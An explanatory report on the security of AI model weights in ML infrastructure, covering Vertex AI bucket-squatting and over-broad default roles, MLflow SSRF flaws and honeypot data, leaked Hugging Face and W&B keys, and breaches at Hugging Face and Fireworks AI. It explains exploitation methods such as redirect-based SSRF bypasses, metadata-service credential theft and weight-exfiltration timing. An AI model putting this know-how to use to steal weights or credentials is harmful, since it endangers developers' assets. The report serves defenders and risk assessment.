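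Bucket names are unique across all of Google Cloud, so an outsider who knew the project's ID could create the bucket first. The developer's next upload would then go to the outsider's bucket. The attack worked only if the project didn't already have its default bucket in that region, so a team that had been using the default for months was safe.

Hadad concentrates on how the attacker could then replace the uploaded model with a malicious one before Google's service read it. In his test, the attacker had about 2.5 seconds to do this, and an automatic program took under 1.5 seconds. The test model was only 601 bytes, so the timing might be different for a large checkpoint. An attacker who only wanted the uploaded model didn't have to replace it, because the weights were already in the attacker's bucket.

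If the swap succeeded, the attacker's code ran when the developer deployed the model, and it could steal a token for the service identity. Hadad used this token to read files from other deployments, including a complete model with its trained weights. Those deployments were in the same tenant project, so they belonged to the same customer. The "cross-tenant" in the article's title refers to the attacker, who worked from an unrelated Google Cloud account.

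The token belonged to a service identity called "custom-online-prediction", the same name that appeared in the 2024 ModeLeak research. Google had fixed ModeLeak by then, yet code inside one deployed model could again read other models' files. Hadad doesn't discuss the earlier fix, so it is unclear whether Google had left this access in place or restored it later.

Hadad reported the flaw on 5 March 2026. Google added a random part to the bucket's name in version 1.144.0 on 31 March and a check on the bucket's owner in version 1.148.0 on 15 April. Hadad lists versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0 as affected because he tested those, but the versions between 1.140.0 and the first fix were probably affected too. He recommends 1.148.0 or later.

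### Broad default roles in Vertex AI

Google has been less willing to treat broad default permissions as flaws. In *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) examined Vertex AI's version of Ray, software for spreading a large job across a cluster of machines. They found that someone with the Vertex AI Viewer role, which is meant to be read-only, could open a command line with full control of the cluster's main machine. That person could then get a token for the cluster's service identity and use it to read and write the project's storage buckets.

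The attack works only in a project that has a Ray cluster, and the token can't be used to take over other accounts. Neither limit protects a checkpoint stored in the same project as a cluster. The service identity is the Custom Code Service Agent, the same one that gave Unit 42's training job its access in 2024.

Shparaga and Hasson, of the security company XM Cyber, found a similar problem in Agent Engine, a Vertex AI service for running AI agents. Someone with permission to update an agent could add code to it and use its service identity to read the project's buckets. Google replied to both reports that the services were "working as intended" and passed the findings to its product team to decide whether they needed a fix.

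Unit 42's *Double Agents* confirms the finding about Agent Engine. The researchers deployed their own agent that revealed its credentials, then used these to read every bucket in the customer's project. A company could therefore expose its checkpoints by running an unrelated chatbot in the same project.

Unit 42 describes only its own test of this method in a controlled environment. OECD's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026), an AI-generated entry dated 31 March in a public incident monitor, could give the impression that criminals had used the method.

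After Unit 42's report, Google changed its documentation to explain which identities Vertex AI uses and what they can reach. Google also recommends that customers replace the default identity with their own service account, which should have only the permissions the agent needs. Unit 42 says its test code may no longer work because Google has since changed how developers deploy agents.

Google's position is easier to defend for Agent Engine than for Ray. A person who can change an agent's code is already a trusted developer, and the customer can give the agent a narrower account. The Viewer role is different because an administrator who assigns it can reasonably assume that its holder can't run code or change files. Suppose the company with the 140-gigabyte checkpoint lets ten researchers read the bucket and gives another fifty employees the Viewer role to follow the team's progress. If the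 project also has a Ray cluster with the default settings that Shparaga and Hasson tested, all sixty can copy the checkpoint, but the bucket's access list shows only the ten researchers and a Google service identity.

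## Attacks seen on live MLflow servers

Researchers reached models on Vertex AI by taking over the service identities that Google's software runs under. MLflow servers have service identities too, and in August 2026 attackers were trying to steal the credentials for those identities. The security company watchTowr saw the attempts on decoy servers it runs to attract attackers. The attackers exploited CVE-2026-64849, a flaw that let outsiders send requests through an MLflow server. In its published statements, watchTowr describes attempts to get cloud credentials but doesn't mention stolen models.

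### Server-side request forgery and the metadata service

CVE-2026-64849 is a server-side request forgery (SSRF), a flaw that lets an outsider make a server send requests to addresses the outsider can't reach. Companies often keep databases and administration pages on an internal network that refuses connections from outside. A tracking server on that network can connect to them, so an attacker can read internal pages from outside if they can choose where the server sends a request and see the reply.

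On a cloud machine, the most valuable internal address is usually the metadata service, which gives programs on the machine temporary credentials for the machine's service identity. It requires no password because only software on the machine should be able to reach it. SSRF gets around this protection by making software on the machine send the request, so the attacker can get the credentials without running any code there.

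A cloud role keeps credentials off the server's disk, but an attacker can still use SSRF to get them from the metadata service.

A tracking server is a useful place for an attacker to send such requests from because, under proxied access, its service identity must be able to read every checkpoint that users log. A public web server's identity might be able to read only images. CrowdSec's *MLflow Authentication Bypass (CVE-2026-2652)* adds that an MLflow server holds credentials for its database and often for the machines that train and run models.

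### How attackers got past MLflow's check

MLflow had SSRF flaws before this one. CVE-2023-6974, from December 2023, let attackers reach internal web servers through MLflow until version 2.9.2. A less severe flaw in MLflow's gateway for language models followed in June 2025. OSV's *MLFlow SSRF via gateway_proxy_handler* (2025) attributes it to a missing check on part of the address and gives it a severity score of 5.8, with no impact on confidentiality.

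The 2026 flaws concern webhooks, messages that a server sends to a user-chosen web address when something happens. A team might use one to start tests whenever someone registers a model. Because users supply the addresses, MLflow needs to distinguish a team's testing service from an internal address that users shouldn't reach.

According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-2393* (2026), MLflow at first accepted any webhook address without checking it, so a user could point a webhook at the metadata service. GitLab lists version 3.9.0 as the fix, but the maintainers' advisory on the next flaw, which Endor Labs' *MLflow* reproduces, dates the address check to 3.10.0. An administrator who upgraded only to 3.9.0 may therefore have had no protection.

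The check in 3.10.0 required an HTTPS address and rejected it if the host name resolved to an internal machine. CVE-2026-64849 allowed attackers to bypass this check in two ways.

The more reliable way used a redirect, a reply that sends the requester to another address. An attacker could create a webhook pointing to their own public website, which passed the check, and have that website redirect MLflow to an internal address. MLflow followed the redirect without checking the new address.

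The other way was for an attacker who controlled the host name to change its address after MLflow checked it. This worked because MLflow looked up the name again when it connected. Several of MLflow's path traversal flaws arose from the same kind of mismatch between what it checked and what it used.

The attacker could read the reply because MLflow's function for testing webhooks sends a trial message and shows the user the response. Anyone who could connect to a server without a login could use this function. Some kinds of redirect also let the attacker send data to internal services without seeing the reply. Endor Labs lists services that an attacker might shut down this way. A shutdown would disrupt a company's work but wouldn't expose its models.

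The person who reported the flaw demonstrated it on MLflow 3.13.0. They had no cloud server to test, so they put a made-up secret on a local service and got MLflow to return it. This shows that MLflow would return a reply from an internal service, but not that a real metadata service would have given MLflow credentials.

The new flaw has a score of 9.3 and CVE-2026-2393 has 7.1, though both have the same confidentiality and integrity ratings. The scores differ because they assume that CVE-2026-2393 requires an account and that only the new flaw affects systems beyond MLflow. Neither distinction matters much on a default server, which has no login and could reach the metadata service through either flaw.

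Version 3.15.0 moved the check to the moment of connection. MLflow now checks the address it has actually connected to before sending anything, and repeats this for every redirect. This design is better because it leaves no gap between checking the address and using it.

Even so, researchers reported four ways around it by September. IPv6, the newer type of internet address, can contain an older IPv4 address, and the check didn't decode some of these embedded addresses, so an internal address could look like a public one. MLflow fixed this in 3.16.0, which the maintainers recommend for networks that use IPv6 or translate between the two types.

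Another SSRF flaw, CVE-2026-115886, became public on 23 October 2026. According to *MLflow < 3.17.0*, outsiders could exploit it without a login through TruLens, a third-party scorer that MLflow supports. The entry doesn't explain the cause further, and it lists the flaw as not being in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. Version 3.17.0 fixes the flaw. It came out at least ten days before the flaw became public, since Releasebot dates the next release to 13 October.

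### Whether versions before 3.3.0 were affected

Reports disagree about which versions CVE-2026-64849 affected. Arghire quotes watchTowr as saying that it affected all versions before 3.15.0, and NVD's *CVE-2026-64849 Detail* (2026) gave the same range in August. The security company Rapid7 (2026) gives 3.3.0 as the first affected version, as does SIRP's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026), a copy of the record last modified on 2 October.

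The narrower range is correct. According to the maintainers' advisory, the flaw is in registry webhooks, which MLflow lists as a new feature in version 3.3.0, so older servers had no webhooks to exploit. Version 3.3.0 came out on 19 August 2025, according to *pypi mlflow 3.3.0* (2025). Running an older version offers little protection, though, because those servers still have many of the file-read flaws that MLflow fixed later.

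Versions 3.3.0 to 3.9.0 were in some ways less secure than later ones because they had the webhooks but not the check, so an attacker could point a webhook directly at an internal address.

### The attacks of August 2026

The flaw got its CVE number on 17 August 2026, and watchTowr saw attackers exploiting it within hours. On 19 August, CISA added it to the catalogue, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *MLflow security advisory (AV26-832)* (2026) confirms. CISA set a 2 September deadline for fixing it, according to The DropTimes' *Actively Exploited MLflow Flaw Can Expose Cloud Credentials*. SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-64849* notes that the deadline binds only US federal agencies.

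The flaw was public 52 days before the CVE, so the attackers may have been slower than "within hours" suggests. One researcher reported it privately to the maintainers on 12 June, and a second described it in a public post on MLflow's GitHub page on 26 June. Cyber Daily's *Patch now! Hackers targeting critical vulnerability in AI engineering platform MLflow* (2026) dates the formal disclosure to 2 August, which still gave attackers 15 days to prepare. watchTowr's report doesn't establish whether anyone used the flaw during those weeks.

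CISA adds flaws to the catalogue "based on evidence of active exploitation", according to its bulletin about a different product (CISA, 2026). MITRE's *MLflow* (2026) includes CISA's assessment that attackers are exploiting CVE-2026-64849 and can automate the attack. The public record doesn't describe the evidence, name a victim or mention stolen models. CISA may have relied partly on watchTowr's decoys, so its listing may not independently confirm watchTowr's report.

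### What the decoys recorded

A decoy server, or honeypot, looks like a real installation but has no legitimate users, so almost every request to it comes from someone scanning or attacking. Yordan Ganchev of watchTowr told Cyber Daily that attackers were targeting cloud-hosted MLflow servers "in an attempt to extract credentials and secrets" from well-known internal addresses. In another statement, which Arghire quotes, watchTowr goes further and says attackers are reaching metadata services and exfiltrating credentials. The first statement fits the evidence better, because an attack on a decoy shows what the attacker wanted, but the decoy contains real credentials only if its owner put them there.

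Decoys are good evidence of how quickly attacks start, which flaws attackers use and what they look for first. They can also help show whether attackers choose their targets. Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* describes decoys spread over several cloud providers and regions, which makes it easier to tell internet-wide scanning from an attack on one organisation. The MLflow attackers don't seem to have chosen specific targets. According to GajShield's *Attackers exploit MLflow SSRF flaw to steal cloud credentials and secrets*, watchTowr reported "indiscriminate scanning" for exposed servers.

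The number of requests is less informative. eSecurity Planet's *AI Deployments Targeted in 91,000+ Attack Sessions* covers decoys that the security company GreyNoise ran between October 2025 and January 2026. Two IP addresses produced 80,469 of the sessions. GreyNoise thought bug-bounty researchers might have run another campaign, so even real attempts to exploit a decoy may not come from criminals.

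Decoys can't show how many real companies had a vulnerable server on the internet, what those servers' service identities could read, or what the attackers did next. Download figures don't provide this information either, and Robbie Mueller of the security company ArmorCode told Cyber Daily that he would be cautious about using them to estimate exposure.

One vendor, Rescana, claims that attackers succeeded. Its *Active Exploitation of MLflow SSRF Vulnerability (CVE-2026-64849) Enables Cloud Credential Theft* refers to "several confirmed incidents" in which attackers stole cloud credentials, then installed cryptocurrency miners or created accounts for themselves. Confirmed thefts would be much stronger evidence than watchTowr's, but Rescana names no victim and doesn't say who confirmed the incidents. It cites a news report, social media posts and general catalogues.

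Rescana also wrongly says that attackers put the malicious address in a request to register a model. According to the maintainers' advisory, the address goes in the webhook settings. The incidents may have happened, since the flaw is real and attackers were clearly trying to use it, but the claim remains unverified without an account from a victim or investigator. Rescana doesn't mention anyone copying a model.

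CISA's catalogue also doesn't record any ransomware attack that used the flaw. SIRP's October copy of the catalogue still lists ransomware use as "Unknown". SOCRadar explains that "Unknown" means CISA hasn't confirmed a case, which doesn't rule one out.

### What attackers wanted from other AI servers

CrowdSec, a security company that collects reports of attacks from its users' systems, saw a separate set of attempts to exploit CVE-2026-2652, the flaw that left MLflow's job service open even when an administrator had turned on a login. CrowdSec counted 352 signals from 129 addresses over 17 days, the first on 20 July 2026. That was five months after MLflow released the fix and two months after the CVE was published. The flaw was not in CISA's catalogue, though attackers may be trying it.

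CrowdSec classifies 79% of the attempts as aimed at taking over infrastructure, 17% at preparing for ransomware and 5% at stealing data. It concludes that attackers want "the machine, not the models". This is plausible, because a criminal can make money from almost any cloud machine, while a stolen model needs a buyer or a use. But CrowdSec doesn't explain how it determined the aims, and the published test for this flaw only requests a list of jobs from the server, which someone could do for any purpose.

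More than half of the targeted organisations were in commerce, and about a third were small offices. CrowdSec infers that someone had set up these servers for a project. Few of them are likely to have held a model worth stealing, so the figures are weak evidence of what an attacker would do on an AI developer's server. An attacker who took over such a server would probably also get its service identity, whether or not they were after the models.

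*Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, by the cloud security company Wiz, gives more detail about what attackers do once they get in. Wiz ran decoys of LiteLLM, Flowise, LangChain, Langflow, ChromaDB, Ollama and other AI services. Wiz doesn't name MLflow among them, so the findings apply to MLflow only by analogy.

Attackers on these decoys mostly installed cryptocurrency miners and looked for keys. One decoy ran LiteLLM, which forwards requests to commercial language models and can hold a company's keys for all of them. Its master key wasn't in a file on disk, so the attackers extracted it from the running program. This required some knowledge of LiteLLM, which suggests that attackers have begun to write tools specifically for AI software. On another decoy, an attacker hid a miner in a folder named like one that an AI coding assistant creates.

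Wiz doesn't report anyone stealing model files, but its decoys weren't a good test of whether attackers would. LiteLLM forwards requests to models that run elsewhere, and people mostly use Ollama to run models that anyone can download. A decoy containing what looked like a company's private checkpoint would be a better test.

Wiz also found that attackers often start exploiting a flaw before it has a CVE, as soon as the fix appears in a project's public code. If they did the same with MLflow, some attacks began before the August warnings, and a company that updated its server on 17 August can't assume it was in time.

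### From a stolen credential to a checkpoint

An attacker who exploits CVE-2026-64849 still needs several more steps to get a model. The table shows what each step requires if the company stores its checkpoints in Amazon S3.

| Step | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Get the credential | A server with a cloud role, and a metadata service that answers a simple request |
| Use it from another computer | No rule that restricts the role to the company's network |
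| Find the checkpoint | The file's address from the tracker, or permission to list buckets and their contents |
| Copy the checkpoint | Permission to read files in that bucket |
| Decrypt the checkpoint | Permission to use the encryption key, if the company manages its own |

The first step is harder than most reports suggest. The newer version of Amazon's metadata service, IMDSv2, requires a program to get a token and include it in any request for credentials. Google's and Microsoft's services require a special header, which is an extra line in the request. The maintainers' advisory doesn't describe a way for the attacker to add the token or the header, so the flaw on its own would probably work against Amazon machines that still accept requests without a token, but not against a typical machine on the other two clouds. Rescana lists all three clouds as targets, but an attacker can send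 a request to a metadata service without getting a credential back.

The middle steps are easier. A server open to this attack has no login, so the attacker can usually look up the checkpoint's address in the tracker. Without the tracker's records, they would need permission to list the buckets, which a carefully limited role might not include.

Under proxied access, the role can already read and decrypt every logged checkpoint. Temporary credentials usually last hours, which is long enough to copy the 140-gigabyte checkpoint from the earlier example. If they expired, the attacker could repeat the attack to get new ones.

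As with CVE-2023-1177, though, if the server requires no login, an outsider can usually download logged checkpoints without exploiting the flaw. The stolen credential is therefore mainly useful for reaching other files that the role can read. If the role allows writing, the attacker can also replace files there. Mueller told Cyber Daily that in the worst case, an attacker would use the credential to explore the rest of the company's cloud. How far they get depends on the credential's permissions.

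The lack of reported model thefts may partly reflect a lack of records. Someone who downloaded a checkpoint from an unprotected MLflow server in the ordinary way would not have exploited any CVE, so a count of exploitation attempts would probably miss them. Someone who used a stolen credential would bypass the tracker's logs, and Amazon doesn't record reads of individual files in S3 unless the customer turns that on. Many companies would have no record of either kind of theft.

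## Leaked keys and reported intrusions

X-Force Red's exercises showed that an attacker with a working key doesn't need a flaw like CVE-2026-64849. Several security companies have searched public code for such keys, and a few they found gave access to private models. Reports of real intrusions are usually less detailed. One set mentions compromised weights, though not at a tracker.

### Wiz's survey of leading AI companies

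In November 2025, Wiz published the results of a search for keys leaked by companies in the Forbes AI 50, the magazine's list of prominent private AI companies. According to Wiz's *Exposure Report*, 65% of the companies it checked had a verified leak on GitHub. That is about 30 companies, but the exact number is unclear because Wiz excluded "the few" with no presence on GitHub and doesn't say how many there were.

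Wiz focused on places that ordinary scanners skip. A code repository keeps its earlier versions, so a key that a developer removed years ago may still be in the history. Wiz searched full histories, including those of forks (copies of a repository that other people make) and deleted forks. It also searched gists (short pieces of shared code) and the logs of automated jobs. Finally, it searched the personal public repositories of the companies' employees and contributors.

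The search was so wide that a company could count as leaking if one employee had put one company key in a personal project. One company with no public repositories and only 14 members on GitHub had a leak. Another with 60 public repositories and 28 members had none, which Wiz attributes to good key management.

The 65% also covers keys for many kinds of service. Wiz lists W&B and Hugging Face keys among the most common leaked keys that could do damage, but doesn't say how many companies leaked one. The share of companies that exposed models was probably much smaller than 65%.

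Wiz doesn't explain how it verified the leaks. Its earlier post, *Leaking Secrets in the Age of AI*, counted only "validated" secrets to exclude false alarms and test values, but doesn't describe how it validated them either. Researchers usually check whether the service accepts the key, which shows that the key works but not necessarily what it gives access to.

### A company with 1,000 exposed models

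One company in the survey did not give Wiz permission to name it. In a deleted fork, Wiz found the company's token for Hugging Face, which hosts private models as well as open ones. The token gave access to about 1,000 private models. Wiz also found several W&B keys belonging to the company's employees, which exposed "the training data for many private models". Wiz doesn't specify whether that means the datasets themselves or the records of training runs.

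The Hugging Face key gave access to the company's models, but the W&B keys gave access only to information about how it trained them. The difference may be due more to where the company kept its files than to the products themselves. Wiz doesn't mention checkpoints in the W&B accounts, so the company may have kept its weights on Hugging Face and used W&B for everything else. If a company logged its checkpoints to W&B, leaked W&B keys could expose those too.

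Wiz doesn't report downloading any of the 1,000 models or finding signs that someone else had. It also doesn't say how valuable they were. A team that saves every variant it trains could have 1,000 private models and care about only a few, but the token would have given access to those few as well.

The survey also found LangChain's own keys for LangSmith, the company's tool for recording what AI applications do. Some of the keys could read and manage LangChain's whole organisation on the service, so an intruder could have used them to list its members and look through its records. LangChain fixed the leak promptly. Wiz doesn't mention any access to model files.

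### Other counts of leaked keys

An older survey, *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (Lanyado, 2023), looked only for Hugging Face tokens. In November 2023, Lanyado, of the security company Lasso Security, searched GitHub and Hugging Face and found 1,681 tokens that still worked. Lanyado checked each token with Hugging Face, which returned its owner, permissions and the organisations it could reach. The tokens gave access to 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Google.

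Together, the tokens gave access to more than ten thousand private models, an average of about six each. The single token in Wiz's survey, which gave access to 1,000 models, was therefore far from typical. Lanyado also found that 655 of the tokens allowed changes to files as well as reading them.

Lanyado writes that he was able to "steal" the models. He puts the word in quotation marks because he had access to them but doesn't claim to have copied them all. He did download one private model, which belonged to Microsoft. Hugging Face had retired an older type of token, and its own software rejected it at login, but its servers still accepted it for reading. Hugging Face fixed this after Lanyado reported it. The download is better evidence than a count of exposed models because it confirms that someone could use a publicly exposed key to fetch a private model's files.

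In a blog post, GitGuardian, a company that scans code for secrets, counts more than 130,000 leaks of Hugging Face keys on public GitHub in 2025, about the same as in 2024. That is nearly eighty times the number in Lanyado's survey, but the two counts don't show how much the problem has grown because they measure different things. Lanyado counted tokens that worked, while GitGuardian counted leaks and doesn't specify how many of the keys still worked or how often the same one appeared.

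GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that leaked W&B keys increased by 114% in 2025 but gives no total. The blog post puts the increase at 200%. Its figures for LangChain and Perplexity are also nearly 100 points higher than the report's, so it may give each new total as a percentage of the old one. The rise in leaks could reflect a rise in users. GitGuardian also added 105 detectors that year, many of them for AI services, which inflates its overall count of AI keys.

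A key can remain useful to an attacker long after it leaks. GitGuardian retested secrets that had worked in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. It doesn't give separate figures for W&B and Hugging Face keys, but if they last as long, an attacker could find a key in old code and use it to access models that a company trained years after the leak.

Deleting a leaked key from one file may not help much. GitGuardian analysed data that the malicious program Shai-Hulud 2 had stolen from 6,943 machines. The company found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as settings files and the output of earlier jobs. Most of the machines ran automated jobs and were not personal computers.

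Wiz's earlier post reported that notebooks contained more secrets than any other type of file. W&B keys were the third most common secret in notebooks, after keys for Hugging Face and for Microsoft's hosted OpenAI models. They were the most common in shell scripts and YAML files, which are both often used to set up and start training jobs. Of the secrets that could affect a company, 56% were in employees' personal repositories, which the company's own scans might never cover.

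These findings make the MLflow password in Hawkins's notebook look less like an unlucky accident, though the notebook was inside a company and the surveys mostly cover public code. GitGuardian found that internal repositories were six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets, so an intruder inside a company's network probably has a better chance of finding a key. Like the firms that audited the platforms, GitGuardian, Wiz and Lasso sell security products, so they have a reason to publish large numbers.

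### Keys that allow only queries

Some keys let people use a private model without giving them its weights. In 2025, a key leaked from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, that let anyone who found it query private models. Wiz lists the incident among notable leaks. Being able to query the models is not evidence that the key also gave access to their weights.

Once xAI cancelled the key, nobody could use it to send more queries. Cancelling a Hugging Face token can stop further downloads, but a thief who has already copied a checkpoint can keep running it.

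Criminals can make money from query access alone. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes "LLMjacking", in which attackers use a victim's access to language models and often resell it. Google's incident responders saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and some victims lost as much as $1 million. These attackers may find a key that runs a commercial model more convenient than a stolen checkpoint, which they would need their own hardware to run. This is consistent with the decoy-server findings that intruders mostly looked for keys and computing power.

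### Disclosed intrusions at Hugging Face

Hugging Face has disclosed two intrusions relevant to private models. The first, in 2024, affected Spaces, its platform for building and running AI applications. Users give these applications secrets, such as tokens and API keys, for connecting to other services. In its *Space secrets leak disclosure*, Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to the platform and said it suspected that the intruder had reached some of those secrets.

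The disclosure doesn't mention private models. Hugging Face cancelled a number of its own tokens that were among the secrets, and some of these may have given access to private models until then. It could not cancel keys for other companies' services, such as W&B, so it advised users to replace any key or token they had stored in a Space. The disclosure doesn't establish how many secrets the intruder saw or whether anyone used them, and TechTarget titled its report *Hugging Face tokens exposed, attack scope unknown*.

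Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 2026) reported that an intruder had accessed some internal datasets and service credentials. The company said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, but the disclosure did not mention private ones.

Holmes's *Hugging Face Confronts a New Security Flaw; Creators Share Their AI Skepticism* describes a test in which Wiz researchers uploaded a model containing hidden code to Hugging Face, a model hub. The code ran on Hugging Face's servers and let the researchers access and edit customers' private models stored there. The researchers reported what they found. Their test shows that this route to customers' models existed, but not that a criminal had used it.

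### Compromised weights at Fireworks AI

The closest case to a documented theft of weights comes from Fireworks AI, which reported two breaches in October 2026. Fireworks runs open-weight models for other companies and has more than 10,000 customers. It isn't an experiment tracker, but it holds customers' data.

In the first, which Fireworks discovered on 6 October, intruders used its internal credentials to get into customers' accounts. They took billing information and secrets from a limited number of them, according to Greig. In the second, on 24 October, intruders used the systems of an outside cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines to reach those machines and run their own program on them.

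Press reports differ on what happened to the models. Inc. Russia, a business publication, summarises Fireworks' 9 November statement and lists model weights among the data compromised in the second breach. Greig's account of that day's notice mentions datasets and "other AI-related data", which could include weights. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, instead links "partially created" models to the first breach.

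The intruders therefore seem likely to have reached some weights, but not to have taken a valuable private model. Fireworks mainly serves open models, whose weights anyone can download. The partially created models were more likely to be private, perhaps versions that customers were still training. None of the three accounts names a customer whose model was copied, and "compromised" may mean only that the intruders could have read the files. The accounts also don't mention a tracker or registry.

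The breach spread to Cursor, which makes a programming tool, when the intruder obtained an access key that Cursor had given Fireworks. According to Inc. Russia, the intruder then used credentials from the exposed data to publish a malicious software extension. A company that connects its model storage to an outside supplier takes a similar risk, because the supplier's copy of the key can leak even if the company guards its own.

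### Why a theft might not become public

No victim or investigator appears to have publicly reported a theft of weights through an experiment tracker. If such thefts were common, some would probably have come to light by now, for instance when a thief tried to sell a model or put it online. But a thief who only wanted to run or study the model would have no reason to reveal the theft, and the victim might have no record of the download.

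When Wiz told companies in its survey about leaks, almost half of its reports either didn't reach anyone or got no reply. Many of the companies had no official way to receive such reports. A company that doesn't answer a report of a leaked key is unlikely to have checked whether anyone used the key.

Companies that do investigate can keep the result private. The company with 1,000 exposed models is anonymous because it didn't let Wiz name it. Even if it had found that a stranger had downloaded all of them, the public might never have learned. In the Fireworks case, much of the detail came from customers that needed to inform their own users. Uber, for example, notified nearly 150,000 drivers that intruders had taken their personal data. A company that lost only its own checkpoint might have no one outside the company to notify.

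A company's first statement about an incident can also leave out the worst of it. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026) gives a timeline for Notion, a workplace software company that used Fireworks. On 2 November, Fireworks told its partners about the breach, which it believed affected only synthetic test data. Four days later it warned that intruders might have real customer records, and on 8 November it confirmed which ones. Hugging Face was also still checking for effects on customers when it published its notice on 16 July 2026. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the company's findings about customer content to 27 July. Hugging Face later corrected its description of the datasets too.

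## How far the findings apply to frontier developers

Most of the evidence so far concerns tools that any team can download or rent. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, may use different software, and their largest models can be many times the size of the 140-gigabyte checkpoint in the earlier example. Both differences affect how much an intruder could get from a tracker.

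### OpenAI's purchase of Neptune

In December 2025, OpenAI announced an agreement to buy Neptune, whose tracker lets researchers watch a model's training as it happens. According to OpenAI (2025), the two companies had already worked together on tools for comparing thousands of runs, analysing metrics across a model's layers and finding problems. TechInformed reports that OpenAI was using Neptune to monitor training runs for GPT-scale models, and that the software logs thousands of metrics on individual layers. The companies didn't publish a price, but Verdict cites a report in The Information that OpenAI would pay just under $400 million in stock. OpenAI hadn't confirmed that figure.

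In *We are joining OpenAI*, Neptune's chief executive, Niedźwiedź (2025), quotes Szymon Sidor of OpenAI as saying that "Neptune is a metrics dashboard company." If that describes how OpenAI uses Neptune, the tracker is close to the metrics-only arrangement.

Neptune planned to close its service to outside customers by 5 March 2026, including customers who ran the software on their own machines. Once outsiders can't install a tracker, researchers can't audit it as they audited MLflow. If Neptune's code has similar flaws, the public is less likely to hear about them, though an intruder would also have no copy to test attacks on.

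OpenAI is only one developer, and others may work differently. Neptune claims "leading AI labs" as users in its press kit but doesn't name them. Wiz's survey found leaked W&B keys among prominent AI companies, so at least some of these companies use commercial trackers.

### Why the largest checkpoints probably bypass the tracker

Frontier models are so large that developers have a practical reason to keep checkpoints out of the tracker. At two bytes per parameter, a model with one trillion parameters takes up two terabytes. The table shows how long models of different sizes take to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The last two columns are for a compressed copy that uses four bits (half a byte) per parameter.

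| Parameters | Size at two bytes each | Copying time | Size at four bits each | Copying time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 2 minutes | 3.5 GB | 28 seconds |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 35 GB | 5 minutes |
| 1 trillion | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 500 GB | 1.1 hours |

The developer would face the same delay as the thief, because each save of a two-terabyte checkpoint through a tracking server with this connection would take 4.4 hours. MLflow's feature for large uploads would split the file into 20,000 parts. A developer is more likely to write such checkpoints directly from the training machines to fast storage nearby and send only the metrics to the tracker.

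The times in the table assume that the intruder can use the whole connection. Many data centres have much faster connections, and at ten gigabits a second the two-terabyte model would take 27 minutes. Compression helps only an intruder who can run code on a machine that can read the weights, because the intruder has to make the smaller copy before sending it. A checkpoint that includes the optimizer state can be several times larger, but an intruder who only wants to run the model doesn't need to copy that state.

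The public statements about Neptune are consistent with this picture but don't prove it. Sidor described what the product is for, which doesn't establish what its servers have permission to read. Neptune also lists managing "model metadata" among the product's uses, and such metadata can include the location of a model's files. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the company planned to integrate Neptune's tools "deep into our training stack". The integration might only send more metrics to the tracker, or it might connect the tracker to the machines that hold checkpoints. The announcement doesn't specify whether the tracker's service identity can read the checkpoint storage.

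### What a tracker without weights can still give an intruder

Even if OpenAI's tracker contains no checkpoints, its test results and file paths could help an intruder who has access to the storage choose which checkpoint to copy. This saves more time when the models are larger. At one gigabit a second, copying 100 checkpoints of two terabytes each would take more than 18 days, while copying only the best one would take less than five hours.

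Credentials could also connect the tracker to the checkpoint storage. Hawkins points out that notebooks can contain passwords and reveal the address of a tracking server. A training machine needs access to both the tracker, to report metrics, and the storage, to save checkpoints. An intruder who could plant a file in the tracker and get the training machine to load it, as in the attack on ClearML, could then use that machine's access to the storage. But in the simplest set-up, the training script only sends metrics and loads nothing from the tracker, so this attack would fail.

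The records are also valuable in themselves. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how developers could protect the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. According to the study, about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power that a language model needed to reach a given level of performance. The study includes experimental systems among the places where this knowledge is found. An intruder who copied the settings and results of thousands of runs would learn which ideas had worked and which had not. They would still have to train their own model, so the records would be most useful to a rival that already has the computers to do it.

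This kind of theft may not take much skill. The experts in the study rated exposed credentials and configuration mistakes as feasible routes even for an amateur with a few days and $1,000. They were judging the theft of research knowledge in general, and their ratings don't show how well any particular developer protects its tracker. But the same two weaknesses made MLflow and ClearML servers easy to enter.

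### Smaller models in the tracker

The argument from size is much weaker for small models. A model with seven billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes, which a researcher can upload to a tracker in about two minutes. Developers often test an idea on a small model before spending money on a large one, and some trackers save models automatically. A company could therefore keep its flagship checkpoints in a separate, guarded system while dozens of smaller ones accumulate in the tracker.

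OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention logging model files of any size, so it neither supports nor rules out this possibility. The loss would also vary greatly depending on which model was stolen. An abandoned experiment might be worth almost nothing to a thief, but a small model trained to imitate a flagship model could have much of the flagship's ability.

The main public study of weight security, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), does little to fill this gap. It discusses how developers should protect weights during research on large trained models, but leaves aside research on smaller ones. A developer could follow the recommendations for its flagship model and still have no plan for the small models in its tracker.

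### Extra copies and flaws in machine-learning software

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and compiled a list of 38 ways to steal model weights. One is to bypass the main copy's protections by finding another copy that the company guards less carefully, such as a checkpoint left over from training or a researcher's temporary copy that everyone has forgotten.

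A tracker that stores checkpoints routinely creates copies of a model, and MLflow keeps them even after someone deletes the run. At a frontier developer, a leftover copy might be an earlier version of the flagship model with most of the same abilities.

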